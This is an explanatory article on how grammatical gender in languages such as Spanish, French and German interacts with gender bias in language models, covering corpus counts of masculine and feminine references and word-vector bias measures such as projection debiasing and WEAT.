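# Grammatical Gender and Gender Bias in Language Models

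## How grammatical gender works and where bias can enter

Grammatical gender is a class, such as masculine or feminine, to which a language assigns every noun and with which other words must agree. Roughly half of the world's languages have it, according to *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (Stańczak, Du and colleagues, 2023). Spanish, French and German are among them. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) cites a World Bank estimate that 38% of the world's population speaks such a language. Social gender is the gender of a person, with the roles and traits a society attaches to it. Both are involved whenever a text mentions people. For example, a Spanish writer who mentions a teacher must choose between the masculine *profesor* and the feminine *profesora*, while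 an English writer can use "teacher" for either.

Language models pick up prejudices from the large collections of text they learn from. It is unclear how much grammar adds to this bias in gendered languages. Masculine forms used for everyone might lead a model to treat people as men by default, and gendered word endings might lead it to associate jobs with one gender. Or grammar might matter little, because the prejudice comes from what people write about men and women in any language.

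### Classes and agreement

*A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) uses an existing definition of grammatical gender with three conditions: all nouns fall into classes, the words that depend on a noun agree with it, and class membership correlates considerably with sex. Broader definitions drop the last condition. The number of classes varies widely between languages. Danish has two, common and neuter, while Nigerian Fula has around 20.

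In agreement, articles, adjectives and some other words take the form that matches a noun's gender. In Spanish, both the article and the adjective differ between *la mesa blanca* ("the white table") and *el coche blanco* ("the white car"). The linguist Salvador Gutiérrez Ordóñez describes gender as a combining property that every Spanish noun has, whatever its meaning, and denies that its main purpose is to express sex.

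The gender of inanimate nouns is mostly arbitrary. "Flower" is masculine in Italian (*fiore*) and feminine in German (*Blume*), as Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) point out in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*. In Spanish, *mesa* (table) and *mujer* (woman) are both feminine despite having little obvious connection in meaning. However, *Across-language masculinity of oceans and femininity of guitars* lists 58 nouns that have the same gender in all nine Indo-European languages it compares. Of these, 45 are feminine, including the words for night, freedom and guitar. Common ancestry and borrowing probably explain much of this overlap, but it still means a noun's gender and meaning are not fully independent.

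Nouns for people behave differently because their grammatical gender usually matches the gender of the person they refer to. French has *l'enseignant* for a male teacher and *l'enseignante* for a female one. An exception is German *das Mädchen* (the girl), which is neuter. A pronoun some distance after it may be either neuter *es*, agreeing with the noun, or feminine *sie*, agreeing with the girl's gender.

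English is a natural-gender language. Its nouns have no gender classes, most nouns for people apply to any gender, and gender appears mainly in the pronouns *he* and *she*. Turkish and Finnish are genderless, and even their pronouns don't mark gender. Finnish *hän*, for example, means both "he" and "she". Speakers of these languages can still express gender with words such as Turkish *erkek* (man, male) or *kız* (girl). Gygax and colleagues put Basque, which is often grouped with these languages, in a separate category, genderless with a few traces, because some of its suffixes and verb forms mark gender.

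### The masculine generic and the epicene noun

A masculine generic is a masculine form used for a mixed group or for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) gives the French examples *les étudiants* ("the students", both men and women) and *un athlète* in a sentence about what any athlete needs to do. It contrasts these with the specific masculine, as in *cet étudiant* ("this student"), which refers to a man. English has had close parallels in "policemen" and the old generic "he".

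The Real Academia Española (2020), the academy that codifies Spanish, defended the masculine generic when the Spanish government asked it to review the language of the constitution. In its view, the masculine is the unmarked gender, which speakers use when they make no distinction, so *los pasajeros del avión* (the passengers on the plane) includes the women on board. Part of its argument is that an adjective describing a masculine and a feminine noun together takes the masculine plural even when neither noun refers to people. For example, the constitution requires a trade union's structure (feminine) and functioning (masculine) to be *democráticos* (masculine plural).

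That example is good evidence that the default is a rule of grammar, but it does not settle whether the rule holds when the noun refers to people. The Academy itself acknowledges exceptions. It concedes that *los enfermeros* (the nurses) rarely includes women, because nursing was traditionally women's work. It also thinks that *los españoles*, in the article on military obligations, probably meant only men in 1978, when only men had to serve. Whether a masculine plural is generic therefore depends partly on what readers know about society.

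The history of the French rule is also disputed. The Académie française's *La féminisation des noms de métiers, fonctions, grades ou titres* (2014) traces it to Latin and argues that, with two genders available, one had to take on the general meaning, and the masculine did. Gygax and colleagues instead attribute the rule to 17th-century grammarians, who promoted the masculine because they thought men nobler. Writers at the time still commonly used pairs such as *les auteurs et autrices*. Gygax and colleagues also report that readers find the generic meaning hard to activate. The masculine form is spelled the same in its generic and male-specific uses, so a language model can distinguish them only by the surrounding text.

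Epicene nouns, in the Spanish sense of the term, have one form and one grammatical gender for people of any gender. *Persona* and *víctima* are always feminine, and *personaje* (character) is always masculine. Other words agree with the noun's gender, whatever the gender of the person. *El género en español* (2016) gives the sentence *La víctima, un hombre joven, fue trasladada al hospital más cercano*, in which the participle *trasladada* (transferred) is feminine although the victim is a young man. French *personne* works the same way. *Emploi de l'appellation à genre grammatical fixe personne*, from the Office québécois de la langue française, gives the example "Monsieur Dialo est la personne toute désignée", in which *la*, *toute* and *désignée* are feminine although the person is a man. Anyone who counts women by counting feminine words will therefore make errors on these nouns.

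The French word *épicène* can be misleading. The Office québécois de la langue française defines it as a word with the same form in both genders, such as *collègue*, which can be *le* or *la collègue*. Spanish grammar calls nouns of that kind, such as *pianista*, "common" as to gender.

### Representation bias and stereotyping bias

Representation bias is an imbalance in how often a text refers to people of different genders. Stereotyping bias is the association of particular roles or traits with one gender. Derner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. A text that mentions five male doctors and one female doctor has representation bias but no stereotyping bias, because the men and the woman have the same job. A text that mentions five male doctors and five female nurses has stereotyping bias but no representation bias, because it mentions men and women equally often but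 gives them different jobs.

A standard measure of association makes the difference exact. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, a doctoral thesis, uses pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(male, doctor) = log₂ [ p(male, doctor) / (p(male) × p(doctor)) ]

In the text with six doctors, p(male, doctor) is 5/6, p(male) is 5/6 and p(doctor) is 1. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm, the PMI, is 0, so there is no association. In the text with doctors and nurses, all three probabilities are 1/2. The ratio is 2 and the PMI is 1.

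When a model continues a sentence about a doctor, however, the relevant figure is the share of doctors who are men, which is five in six in one text and all of them in the other. Either text would push the model towards a male doctor, so a test needs to include nurses as well to tell the two biases apart.

The definition of representation bias also needs a baseline. Derner and colleagues use each gender's share of the population, and in samples of Spanish text they count about four to six masculine references to people for each feminine one. They include masculine generics in the masculine total because they argue that the convention itself makes women less visible. Someone who shares the Academy's view would object to counting them this way.

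### How a model learns from text

In the 1950s, linguists proposed that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Word vectors apply this idea by representing each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that occur near it. One popular method, the skip-gram model of the program word2vec, goes through a text word by word and predicts the neighbours of each word within a few positions on either side. After each prediction, it adjusts the numbers so that a word's vector fits its actual neighbours better than it fits words drawn at random. *Médico* and *enfermera* both occur near words about hospitals and patients, so their vectors end up close together.

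Word2vec gives each word a single vector. Newer models compute a contextual vector, a new one for each sentence in which the word appears. The models behind chatbots learn by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Given *El médico estaba*, "the doctor was", the model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the item that comes next in the text. Other models learn by filling in a hidden word in the middle of a sentence.

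Language models learn gender agreement from text rather than from explicit rules. After a masculine subject in Spanish, *cansado* (tired, masculine) is far more likely than *cansada* (feminine), and a model that ignores gender will keep getting such endings wrong. Training on Spanish therefore rewards a model for tracking gender in almost every sentence about a person, while training on English does so mostly at pronouns.

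### One sentence in Spanish and English

Take the sentence "The doctor was tired; the nurse was new." A likely Spanish version, with the words that reveal gender in bold, is:

**El médico** estaba **cansado**; **la enfermera** era **nueva**.

Six of the eight Spanish words mark gender (all but the two verbs), while none of the eight English words does. The English sentence could describe any of four pairings of men and women, so a translator into Spanish has to choose one. A model that writes from left to right makes this choice very early, because the feminine *médica* is hardly possible after *el*.

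The version above makes the doctor male and the nurse female. The masculine generic could explain the doctor, since the doctor's gender is unknown and the masculine is the default. But by the same rule, the nurse should have been *el enfermero*. The feminine form is therefore more informative, because it suggests that an association between nursing and women has overridden the default.

Gender information can reach a model from such a sentence by three routes:

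- the form of the person noun, *médico* as against *médica*;
- the agreeing forms around it, *el* and *cansado* as against *la* and *cansada*;
- the content words around it, here the choice to call the doctor tired and the nurse new.

The content route exists in English as well. One sentence proves nothing, but if thousands of texts describe male doctors as overworked and female nurses as inexperienced, a model can learn the pattern without a single gendered ending. Other nouns open and close the routes differently:

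| Sentence | Person noun | Agreeing forms | Content words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *El médico estaba cansado* | masculine | masculine | "tired" |
| *El pianista estaba cansado* | same form for both genders | masculine | "tired" |
| *La víctima estaba cansada* | feminine for anyone | feminine for anyone | "tired" |
| The doctor was tired | no mark | no mark | "tired" |

Only the words that agree with *pianista* show whether it is masculine or feminine. The Office québécois de la langue française's *Appellations de personnes épicènes* describes the same pattern in French, where the determiner, adjective or participle marks the gender of a noun that has one form for both, unless that word is invariable too. Agreement with *víctima* is just as visible, but it doesn't indicate the person's gender.

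This makes it hard to separate bias conveyed by explicit marking from bias conveyed by context. Stańczak distinguishes structural bias, which shows in grammatical form, from contextual bias, which lies in tone and choice of words. But for a program that learns from neighbouring words, *cansado* is part of the context of *médico*, and its *-o* marks gender as explicitly as the noun's does. Gonen and colleagues describe the effect for things as well as people. Italian *viaggio* (journey, masculine) appears with *lungo* (long) and *gita* (trip, feminine) with *lunga*, so two nouns of similar meaning occur near different words.

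The ending of *cansado* belongs to the agreement route, and its lemma, the dictionary form without endings for gender, number or tense, belongs to the content route. An experimenter can separate the two by replacing every neighbouring word with its lemma, so that *cansado* and *cansada* become the same word. If a link between *enfermera* and "new" remains after this replacement, agreement does not explain it.

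## Counting references to men and women in training text

A simple way to look for representation bias is to count pronouns. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted them in the English text used to train ELMo, an early model that produced contextual vectors. They found 5.3 million male pronouns (*he*, *his*, *him*) and 1.6 million female ones, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. They also counted how often the pronouns occurred together with job words. For stereotypically male jobs, the counts were 170,000 for male pronouns and 33,000 for female ones. For stereotypically female jobs, they were 81,000 and 36,000. The corpus therefore had both kinds of bias, because male pronouns were more common with both groups of jobs and the ratio shifted with the stereotype.

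### Why English word lists fail in Spanish

Counts in English text usually rely on a short list of gendered words. Derner and colleagues use nine male words (*he, him, his, himself, man, men, he's, boy, boys*) and their nine female counterparts. This works tolerably well because English shows gender mainly in pronouns.

A Spanish translation of the word list would miss most references to men and women. Spanish usually drops the subject pronoun, so "she was tired" becomes *estaba cansada*, and *su libro* can mean "his book" or "her book". Gender is instead marked on thousands of nouns such as *profesora*, too many for a short list.

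Counting every masculine and feminine word overcounts references to people, because it includes words for things such as tables and cars. In 1,000 Spanish sentences from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, Derner and colleagues found 3,531 masculine and 3,131 feminine nouns and pronouns. Only 677 of these words, about one in ten, referred to people, and of those 541 were masculine and 136 feminine, a ratio of about four to one. The overall count obscures this imbalance because most of the words referred to things, and those were almost evenly split, with roughly 2,990 masculine and 2,995 feminine.

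### A count that uses a language model

To separate people from things, Derner and colleagues give the sorting to a large language model. Their program sends it one sentence at a time, with five worked examples and an instruction in Spanish. The model has to do three things:

1. list all the nouns and pronouns in the sentence;
2. mark each one as referring to a person or not;
3. give its grammatical gender.

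The researchers then divide the number of masculine person words by the number of feminine ones. They leave out adjectives, which take their gender from a noun, and surnames. They keep first names and titles, so one person can be counted more than once. In one worked example, "Mi colega Sr. Allan Hofmann" adds three masculine references: *colega*, *Sr.* and *Allan*. Formal address can therefore push the ratio up in a parliament where most of the people addressed are men.

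The team checked the method against 100 hand-labelled sentences in Spanish and 100 in Valencian, the form of Catalan spoken around Valencia. A word counted as correct only if the model found it and got both labels right. The best of five models, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F-score of 90.24% in Spanish and 84.43% in Valencian. The F-score combines precision (the share of returned words that are correct) with recall (the share of hand-labelled words that the model found).

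These scores cover all nouns and pronouns, most of which refer to things, so a model could score well while making many mistakes on words for people. The Spanish test sentences all came from Europarl, so the accuracy on news and web pages is unknown. Still, the errors could turn parity into a ratio of 4 to 1 only if they were mostly on words for people and mostly in one direction.

For the main count, the team drew two samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each of four Spanish-English collections: Europarl, CCAligned (web pages), Global Voices (articles translated by volunteers) and WMT-News (news used in translation research). The word counts below are for the first sample, and the ratios are for both.

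| Corpus | Spanish person words, masculine to feminine | Spanish ratios | English list words, male to female | English ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 541 to 136 | 3.98, 3.94 | 32 to 23 | 1.39, 1.46 |
| CCAligned | 246 to 61 | 4.03, 4.54 | 16 to 15 | 1.07, 1.07 |
| Global Voices | 869 to 194 | 4.48, 4.39 | 136 to 95 | 1.43, 1.43 |
| WMT-News | 797 to 132 | 6.04, 5.22 | 200 to 65 | 3.08, 3.44 |

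The English ratios come from the word list, and Derner and colleagues warn that they are not directly comparable with the Spanish ones. A ratio of 1.4 in English and 4.0 in Spanish therefore does not mean that the Spanish text is nearly three times as biased. In the first Europarl sample, the list matched 55 English words, while the model found 677 words referring to people in the Spanish versions of the same sentences. For example, *señor Presidente* adds two masculine words to the Spanish count, while "Mr President" adds nothing to the English one.

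Comparisons within one method are safer. The English ratio ranges from near parity on web pages to above 3 in news, although the grammar is the same. In Valencian, the ratios were 2.2 and 2.9 for the bulletins of the University of Alicante, 2.7 and 2.4 for the regional government's journals, and 2.4 and 2.0 for the regional parliament. The regional parliament's ratios are about half the Spanish figure for the European Parliament, even though the two languages have very similar gender rules. The researchers suggest that official Valencian documents may follow more inclusive conventions. The period could also matter, since the Europarl text covers 1996 to 2011, as could the share of women among the politicians.

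### One ratio, several causes

The ratio of male to female references can be high because people write more about men, or because they use masculine generics that the method counts as male. Both depend on which sources are chosen and whether they include translated or machine-written text.

Let g be the share of person references that are masculine generics, and let m be the share of men among the remaining references. The masculine total is then g plus the specific references to men, (1−g)m. The feminine total is (1−g)(1−m). So the ratio is:

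masculine : feminine = (g + (1−g)m) : (1−g)(1−m)

Suppose a corpus has equally many references to specific men and women (m = 0.5), and 60% of its person references are generics (g = 0.6). The masculine share is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the feminine share is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. A corpus with no generics (g = 0) in which 80% of references are to men (m = 0.8) has the same ratio, as does one with g = 0.2 and m = 0.75. The ratio determines only the feminine share, (1−g)(1−m), so it cannot be used to tell whether the imbalance comes from generics or from more frequent references to men.

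Replacing every generic with a pair such as *profesores y profesoras* would balance the count in one corpus and leave the other unchanged. In 100 person words from the corpus with g = 0.6, the 60 generics would become 60 masculine and 60 feminine words. With the 20 words for men and 20 for women already there, this makes 80 masculine and 80 feminine words. The corpus without generics has nothing to replace, so its count would stay at 80 masculine to 20 feminine.

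The labels in the Spanish data do not show which masculines are generic, so g is unknown there, but it has been measured for German. For *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2024), two annotators marked the references to people in 261 press texts by hand. Of the nouns for people, 25% were masculine generics, 23% were masculines for specific men and 27% were epicenes. Where the context made a person's gender clear, men accounted for 80% of the references in news-agency reports, but only 45% in three magazines, one of them a women's magazine.

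With g = 0.25, the formula gives 5.7 to 1 for the news-agency reports (m = 0.8) and 1.4 to 1 for the magazines (m = 0.45). The calculation is rough because the formula leaves out epicenes and uses the same g for both sources, although generics were somewhat more common in the magazines. But it shows how much the ratio depends on the source when the grammar is constant. Without generics, the news-agency ratio would fall only from 5.7 to 4. In Spanish, g may be higher than in German, because the German plural *die Studierenden* (the students) marks no gender, while *los estudiantes* is masculine.

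### How much text is about men

Counting named people avoids the problem of generics such as *les étudiants*, which name no one in particular. De Courson, Richard and Bastin's *Gender Gaps and Stereotypes in the Long Run*, the largest such count in French, covers 3.2 million articles that *Le Monde* published between 1944 and 2024. Their program found 13.9 million mentions of named people and inferred each person's gender from a first name or a title. The share of men fell from 94% to 74% among the people mentioned and from 98% to 76% among those quoted.

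The French rules of agreement did not change over those 80 years and do not affect names, so the fall reflects whom the journalists wrote about. The age of a newspaper archive and its mix of subjects both matter to anyone who trains a model on it. After 2020, only the culture and society sections had less than 70% men, and the share in sport stayed far above that in the other sections.

The recent figure for *Le Monde*, m = 0.74, gives a ratio of 2.8 to 1 without any generics. If a quarter of all references were generics, as in the German press, the ratio would be 4.1 to 1, about the same as in the Spanish samples. This calculation is only an illustration because it mixes data from different languages, but it makes a combination of the two causes more plausible than either cause alone.

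Other French counts give similar values of m:

- *News in Canada.* *Radar de Parité* (2023) covers 282,512 French-language news stories from October 2021 to December 2022. Men made up 71.5% of the people quoted.
- *Broadcasting in France.* Arcom's *La représentation des femmes dans les programmes audiovisuels qui concourent à l’information* (2026), a report by the French broadcasting regulator, covers news programmes and documentaries. Women made up 39% of the people on air, but only 31% of the first names spoken were female.
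- *Politicians in the French press.* In *Combining Objective and Subjective Perspectives for Political News Understanding* (2024), women's share of the mentions of politicians ranges from 16.7% in *Le Monde* to 22.3% in *Le Parisien*.

Comparing coverage of politicians with the seats they hold helps to separate the state of society from journalists' choices. Women held 38% of the seats in the French parliament, so coverage in proportion to seats would have had a ratio of 1.6 men to each woman, but the ratio in *Le Monde* was about 5 to 1. Journalists write far more about presidents and party leaders than about ordinary members, which probably explains part of the gap. Change has also been slow worldwide. The Global Media Monitoring Project counts the people in the news on one day every five years. According to de Courson and colleagues, women made up 17% of them in 1995 and 24% in 2010, with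 little change in the following years. The project's latest round, GMMP (2025), covered 94 countries and again found that women were under-represented.

News is especially skewed toward men, but a training corpus also contains other kinds of text. *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* (2026) divides English-language fiction from 1771 to 1930 into 35,434 passages and uses a program that tracks each character through names, descriptions and pronouns. Mentions of men outnumber mentions of women in 63% of the passages, and women lead in 36%, a ratio of 1.7 to 1 counted in passages rather than words. Even novels from a period when women had few public roles may therefore be less lopsided than a modern newspaper.

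There is less evidence for French. *GeNRe* (2025), which describes a system for rewriting French in gender-neutral terms, used a dictionary of masculine plurals for members of groups, such as *soldats* (soldiers). It found these plurals in 292,076 sentences of French Wikipedia and 106,878 sentences of Europarl. Masculine plurals are common, but a dictionary match does not show whether the plural refers to a mixed group or a group of men.

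### Translated and machine-written text

Comparing translations of the same text holds the content constant and changes only the language. For *The Gender-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate about 30 English nouns for people and relatives, such as "man", "mother" and "parent", into 54 other languages. They then counted the nouns and their translations in several corpora, including about 2,000 English news sentences with professional-style reference translations into many languages, and a sample of 100,000 web documents per language. The table gives approximate word counts for the news sentences, calculated from the published percentages.

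| Language | Translated news, masculine to feminine | Ratio | Ratio in web documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 98 to 80 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| French | 113 to 76 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 156 to 85 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The news sentences describe the same people in all three languages. The number of feminine words barely changes, but the Spanish version has about 60% more masculine words than the English one. Part of the increase comes from words such as *padres*, which can mean "fathers" or "parents" and counts as both masculine and unspecified in the word list. Translators also add gender that the original lacks. In one English headline, a "13-year-old" injured by a shark became *un niño* (a boy) in Spanish.

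French also has the masculine generic, but its increase is much smaller. One likely reason is that French has *parents* where Spanish uses *padres*. The effect of the masculine default therefore depends on which nouns a language has as well as on the rule.

Muller and colleagues caution against comparing languages by these numbers, since the lists do not match exactly across languages. The lists also leave out jobs and roles, where generics such as *los ministros* are common, so the effect of grammar and translation on person words in general could well be larger than a change from 1.2 to 1.8.

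The Spanish ratios of 4 to 6 come from four collections of sentences paired with their translations, so some of the Spanish is translated. Text originally written in Spanish may have a different ratio.

Machine-written text is a newer source, and its effect on the ratio is less obvious. When Derner and colleagues had three small open models continue the openings of Spanish stories, the output had between 2.8 and 3.4 masculine person words for each feminine one. Adding such text to a corpus would keep references to men in the majority. It might still reduce the imbalance, because these ratios are lower than those of the four Spanish collections, but short stories and news reports are too different for a firm conclusion.

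### Whether generics and epicenes should count

Derner and colleagues count generics such as *los profesores* as male, partly because they say naming both genders is now the preferred form, citing guidelines from UN Women. On the Real Academia Española's view, a generic would count as neither male nor female.

Whether to count masculine generics, such as Spanish *los profesores* for a mixed group of teachers, depends on the purpose of the count. Researchers who want to predict which word forms a language model will produce should include them, because each *los profesores* in the training text makes masculine forms more likely, whatever the writer meant. If the aim is to measure how much of the text is about men, they should exclude generics, which would inflate the figure. Neither count can show whether a model treats a generic as a reference to men, as human readers often do.

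The most informative solution is to report generics separately, as the German annotators did. This takes a lot of work, and some cases are hard to classify. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues give the example of the masculine plural *die Psychologen*, used for the psychologists Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman. The phrase refers to two named individuals, as a specific masculine would, but one of them is a woman. Overall agreement between the two annotators was 78%. A language model could do some of this work if the prompt for the Spanish count included one more label, generic or specific.

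Epicene nouns distort the count in the other direction. Derner and colleagues, who classify these nouns by grammatical gender, found 350 in the Spanish samples, 5.8% of all person words, and regard them as a small source of ambiguity. But 258 of the 350 are feminine, mostly *persona*, *personas* and *gente* (people). The eight samples contain only 1,078 feminine person words, so epicenes make up almost a quarter of the apparent references to women. Without epicenes, the overall ratio of masculine to feminine words rises from 4.6 to 1 (4,964 to 1,078) to 5.9 to 1 (4,872 to 820).

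The same rule can count neutral wording as a reference to women. Many writers avoid the generic *los refugiados* (the refugees) by using *las personas refugiadas*, which refers to the same people, but the method counts it as feminine instead of masculine. If official Valencian documents use more phrases of this kind, their lower ratios may partly reflect the word *persona* rather than more frequent mentions of women.

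## Separating grammatical from social gender in word vectors

Counting word pairs can give a misleading picture of stereotypes. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in English than "female nurse". Writers rarely state what readers will assume, so these counts would make nursing look like men's work. A word's vector reflects all the words that appear near it, and the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". The methods for finding stereotypes in word vectors come from work on English, and they go wrong in languages where every noun has a gender.

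### The gender direction in English

Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec vectors trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word, and scaled each vector to length 1. The difference between two vectors can represent a relationship between the words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", but also as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

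To find a gender direction, the team took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man" and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences are not quite parallel, partly because words such as "man" have other uses. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that one line accounts for most of the variation. That line is the gender direction, g. A word's projection on it is:

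w · g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₃₀₀g₃₀₀

Both vectors have length 1, so the projection equals the cosine of the angle between them. If g points from female to male, a positive projection means the word leans male. Among 327 job words, "homemaker" and "nurse" were at the female extreme and "maestro" and "skipper" at the male one. The average size of the projection was 0.08. Ranking the words by projection gave a moderate rank correlation (0.51) with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is.

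To remove the bias, the team subtracted each neutral word's gender component and scaled the remainder back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

For example, if g is (1, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), the projection of w onto g is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling that to length 1 gives (0, 1). The treatment also made pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally distant from every neutral word. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 "she is to he" analogies to be stereotypes before the treatment and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of vector quality barely changed.

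The method needs a list of words that ought to be neutral. This list is easy to make in English because few words are gendered by definition. The team listed 218 gendered words, used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 in a vocabulary of 3 million, and treated the rest as neutral. No Spanish noun is neutral in this sense, and the paper leaves languages with grammatical gender to future work.

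Even in English, the removal eliminates less gender bias than it appears to. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the distances between "neutralised" words still reflect gender, so the bias can be recovered from them. If "nurse" and "receptionist" both lose their projection onto the gender direction but stay close to each other, a program can still group them together.

### The association test

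The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, needs no gender direction. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced it in 2017 as a counterpart to a psychological test of people's implicit associations. It takes two lists of target words, X and Y (for example, career words and family words), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (male words and female words). Each target word w gets a score, its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words:

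s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y. The effect size uses averages instead and divides by the spread of the scores:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

With lists of equal length, d cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if all the career words share one score and all the family words share a lower one. Researchers check whether a result could be due to chance by shuffling the words between X and Y many times and counting how often the shuffled lists give a difference as large as the real one. Stańczak advises caution with the results and cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

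### Male centuries and female soup

Gonen and colleagues applied the projection to vectors from Italian Wikipedia, using the difference between *lui* (he) and *lei* (she) as the gender direction. The masculine noun *secolo* (century) scored +0.073 and the feminine noun *zuppa* (soup) −0.079. In English vectors from the same kind of text, "manager" scores 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but interpreting the Italian scores like the English ones would suggest that *secolo* is at least as strongly associated with men as "manager" is.

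The likely reason is agreement. *Lui* occurs near masculine forms such as *stanco* (tired), and *secolo* occurs near masculine articles and adjectives, so their vectors share something unrelated to men. In *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages*, Onnis and Lim also compared inanimate nouns with anchor words such as "male" and "female" in 26 gendered languages. They found that the nouns lay closer to the anchor that matched their grammatical gender. The effect persisted when they compared nouns with the same meaning across languages, such as Italian *cucchiaio* (masculine), Spanish *cuchara* (feminine) and English "spoon".

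How much grammatical gender distorts a WEAT result depends on the word lists. Suppose there is no stereotype, but agreement gives every masculine noun a score of +0.07 and every feminine noun −0.07. If seven of ten career words are masculine and seven of ten family words are feminine, the career words average 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.028 and the family words average −0.028. The difference between these averages is 0.056 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the effect size is 0.056 / 0.07 = 0.8. This is a large effect by the usual conventions, but it comes entirely from grammar. If all the career words were masculine and all the family words feminine, the effect size would be 2.

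In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) measured both kinds of association in film and television subtitles. They trained ten sets of vectors for each of four languages, using translations of the same 5,700 documents. For the grammatical test, they replaced the career and family words with names of objects that have opposite genders in German and Spanish, such as the words for sun and moon. The table gives average effect sizes, with average p-values in brackets.

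| Language | Careers male, family female | Masculine objects male, feminine objects female |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.6 (below 0.01) | no such classes |
| Dutch | 1.0 (0.03) | no such classes |
| German | 0.85 (0.08) | 1.9 (below 0.01) |
| Spanish | 1.0 (above 0.3) | 1.9 (below 0.001) |

Dutch nouns are common or neuter rather than masculine or feminine, so Dutch belongs with English here. In German and Spanish, the grammatical effect is close to the maximum of 2, and the career-family effect is smaller and not statistically reliable. When McCurdy and Serbetçi compared only masculine nouns, the difference between career and family words disappeared in both languages. It remained among feminine nouns, with an effect size of 1.1 in German. Each of these lists had only five words, and each language had fewer than 3 million words of text, so the details may not hold in larger collections.

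They then replaced all words in the subtitles with their lemmas. The grammatical test statistic fell from 2.62 in German and 2.38 in Spanish to less than 0.2. The career-family association also fell in English, which has no gender agreement on nouns to remove, possibly because lemmatisation replaced "she" with "he" and so erased information about actual men and women along with the grammar. The fall in the career-family association is therefore poor evidence that the stereotype came from grammatical agreement.

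Suitable word lists are hard to find. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined an existing Spanish translation of WEAT and found that nearly all its nouns for science and for art were feminine, among them *geometría* (geometry) and *novela* (novel). Grammatical gender moves both lists closer to the female words, so its effect should mostly cancel out when WEAT compares them. If one list were masculine and the other feminine, the effect would look like a stereotype.

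### Two directions instead of one

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated a separate direction for each kind of gender. They worked with Spanish and French vectors trained on Wikipedia and proceeded in three steps:

1. They took pairs such as *mujer* (woman) and *hombre* (man), subtracted one vector from the other and found the main line of variation, as in the English method. The result, d_PCA, mixes social and grammatical gender, because these words differ in both.
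2. They took about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns and found the line that best separates the two groups, d_g. Most such nouns have no partner in the other gender (there is no masculine form of *agua*, water), so they could not use pairs. They used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which needs only a label for each noun.
3. They subtracted the grammatical part from the first direction, which leaves the semantic direction d_s:

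d_s = d_PCA − (d_PCA · d_g) d_g

The LDA model predicted the grammatical gender of nouns outside its training data with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French. The cosine between the ordinary gender direction, d_PCA, and the grammatical gender direction, d_g, was 0.389. The grammatical component therefore makes up about 15% of the squared length of d_PCA (0.389² ≈ 0.15), and subtracting it turns the direction by only 23 degrees. In a sample of Spanish words that Zhou and colleagues plotted, most inanimate nouns, such as those for "map" and "spoon", lay near zero on the new direction.

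The method may not fully separate grammatical from social gender. The example nouns for the grammatical direction include "woman" as well as "water" and "table". If the list contains many nouns for people, d_g also captures some social gender, which the third step then removes along with grammatical gender.

Job words need a different measure, because a Spanish job usually has two vectors. *Enfermero* (male nurse) should lean male and *enfermera* (female nurse) should lean female, so neither is a stereotype by itself. Zhou and colleagues compare the sizes of the two leans:

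b = | |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |

If *enfermero* scored 0.10 and *enfermera* scored −0.16, b would be 0.06, the difference between their absolute values. Agreement should push the two forms about equally far in opposite directions, so taking this difference removes most of its effect.

The masculine and feminine forms of job words leaned unequally toward their own genders. Zhou and colleagues summed the scores of each gender's forms across a list of jobs. The two totals differed by 3.69 for 58 Spanish jobs and by 2.34 for 23 French jobs, or about 0.06 and 0.10 per job. In their plots of Spanish job words on the semantic direction, the feminine forms lay further to the female side than the masculine forms did to the male side.

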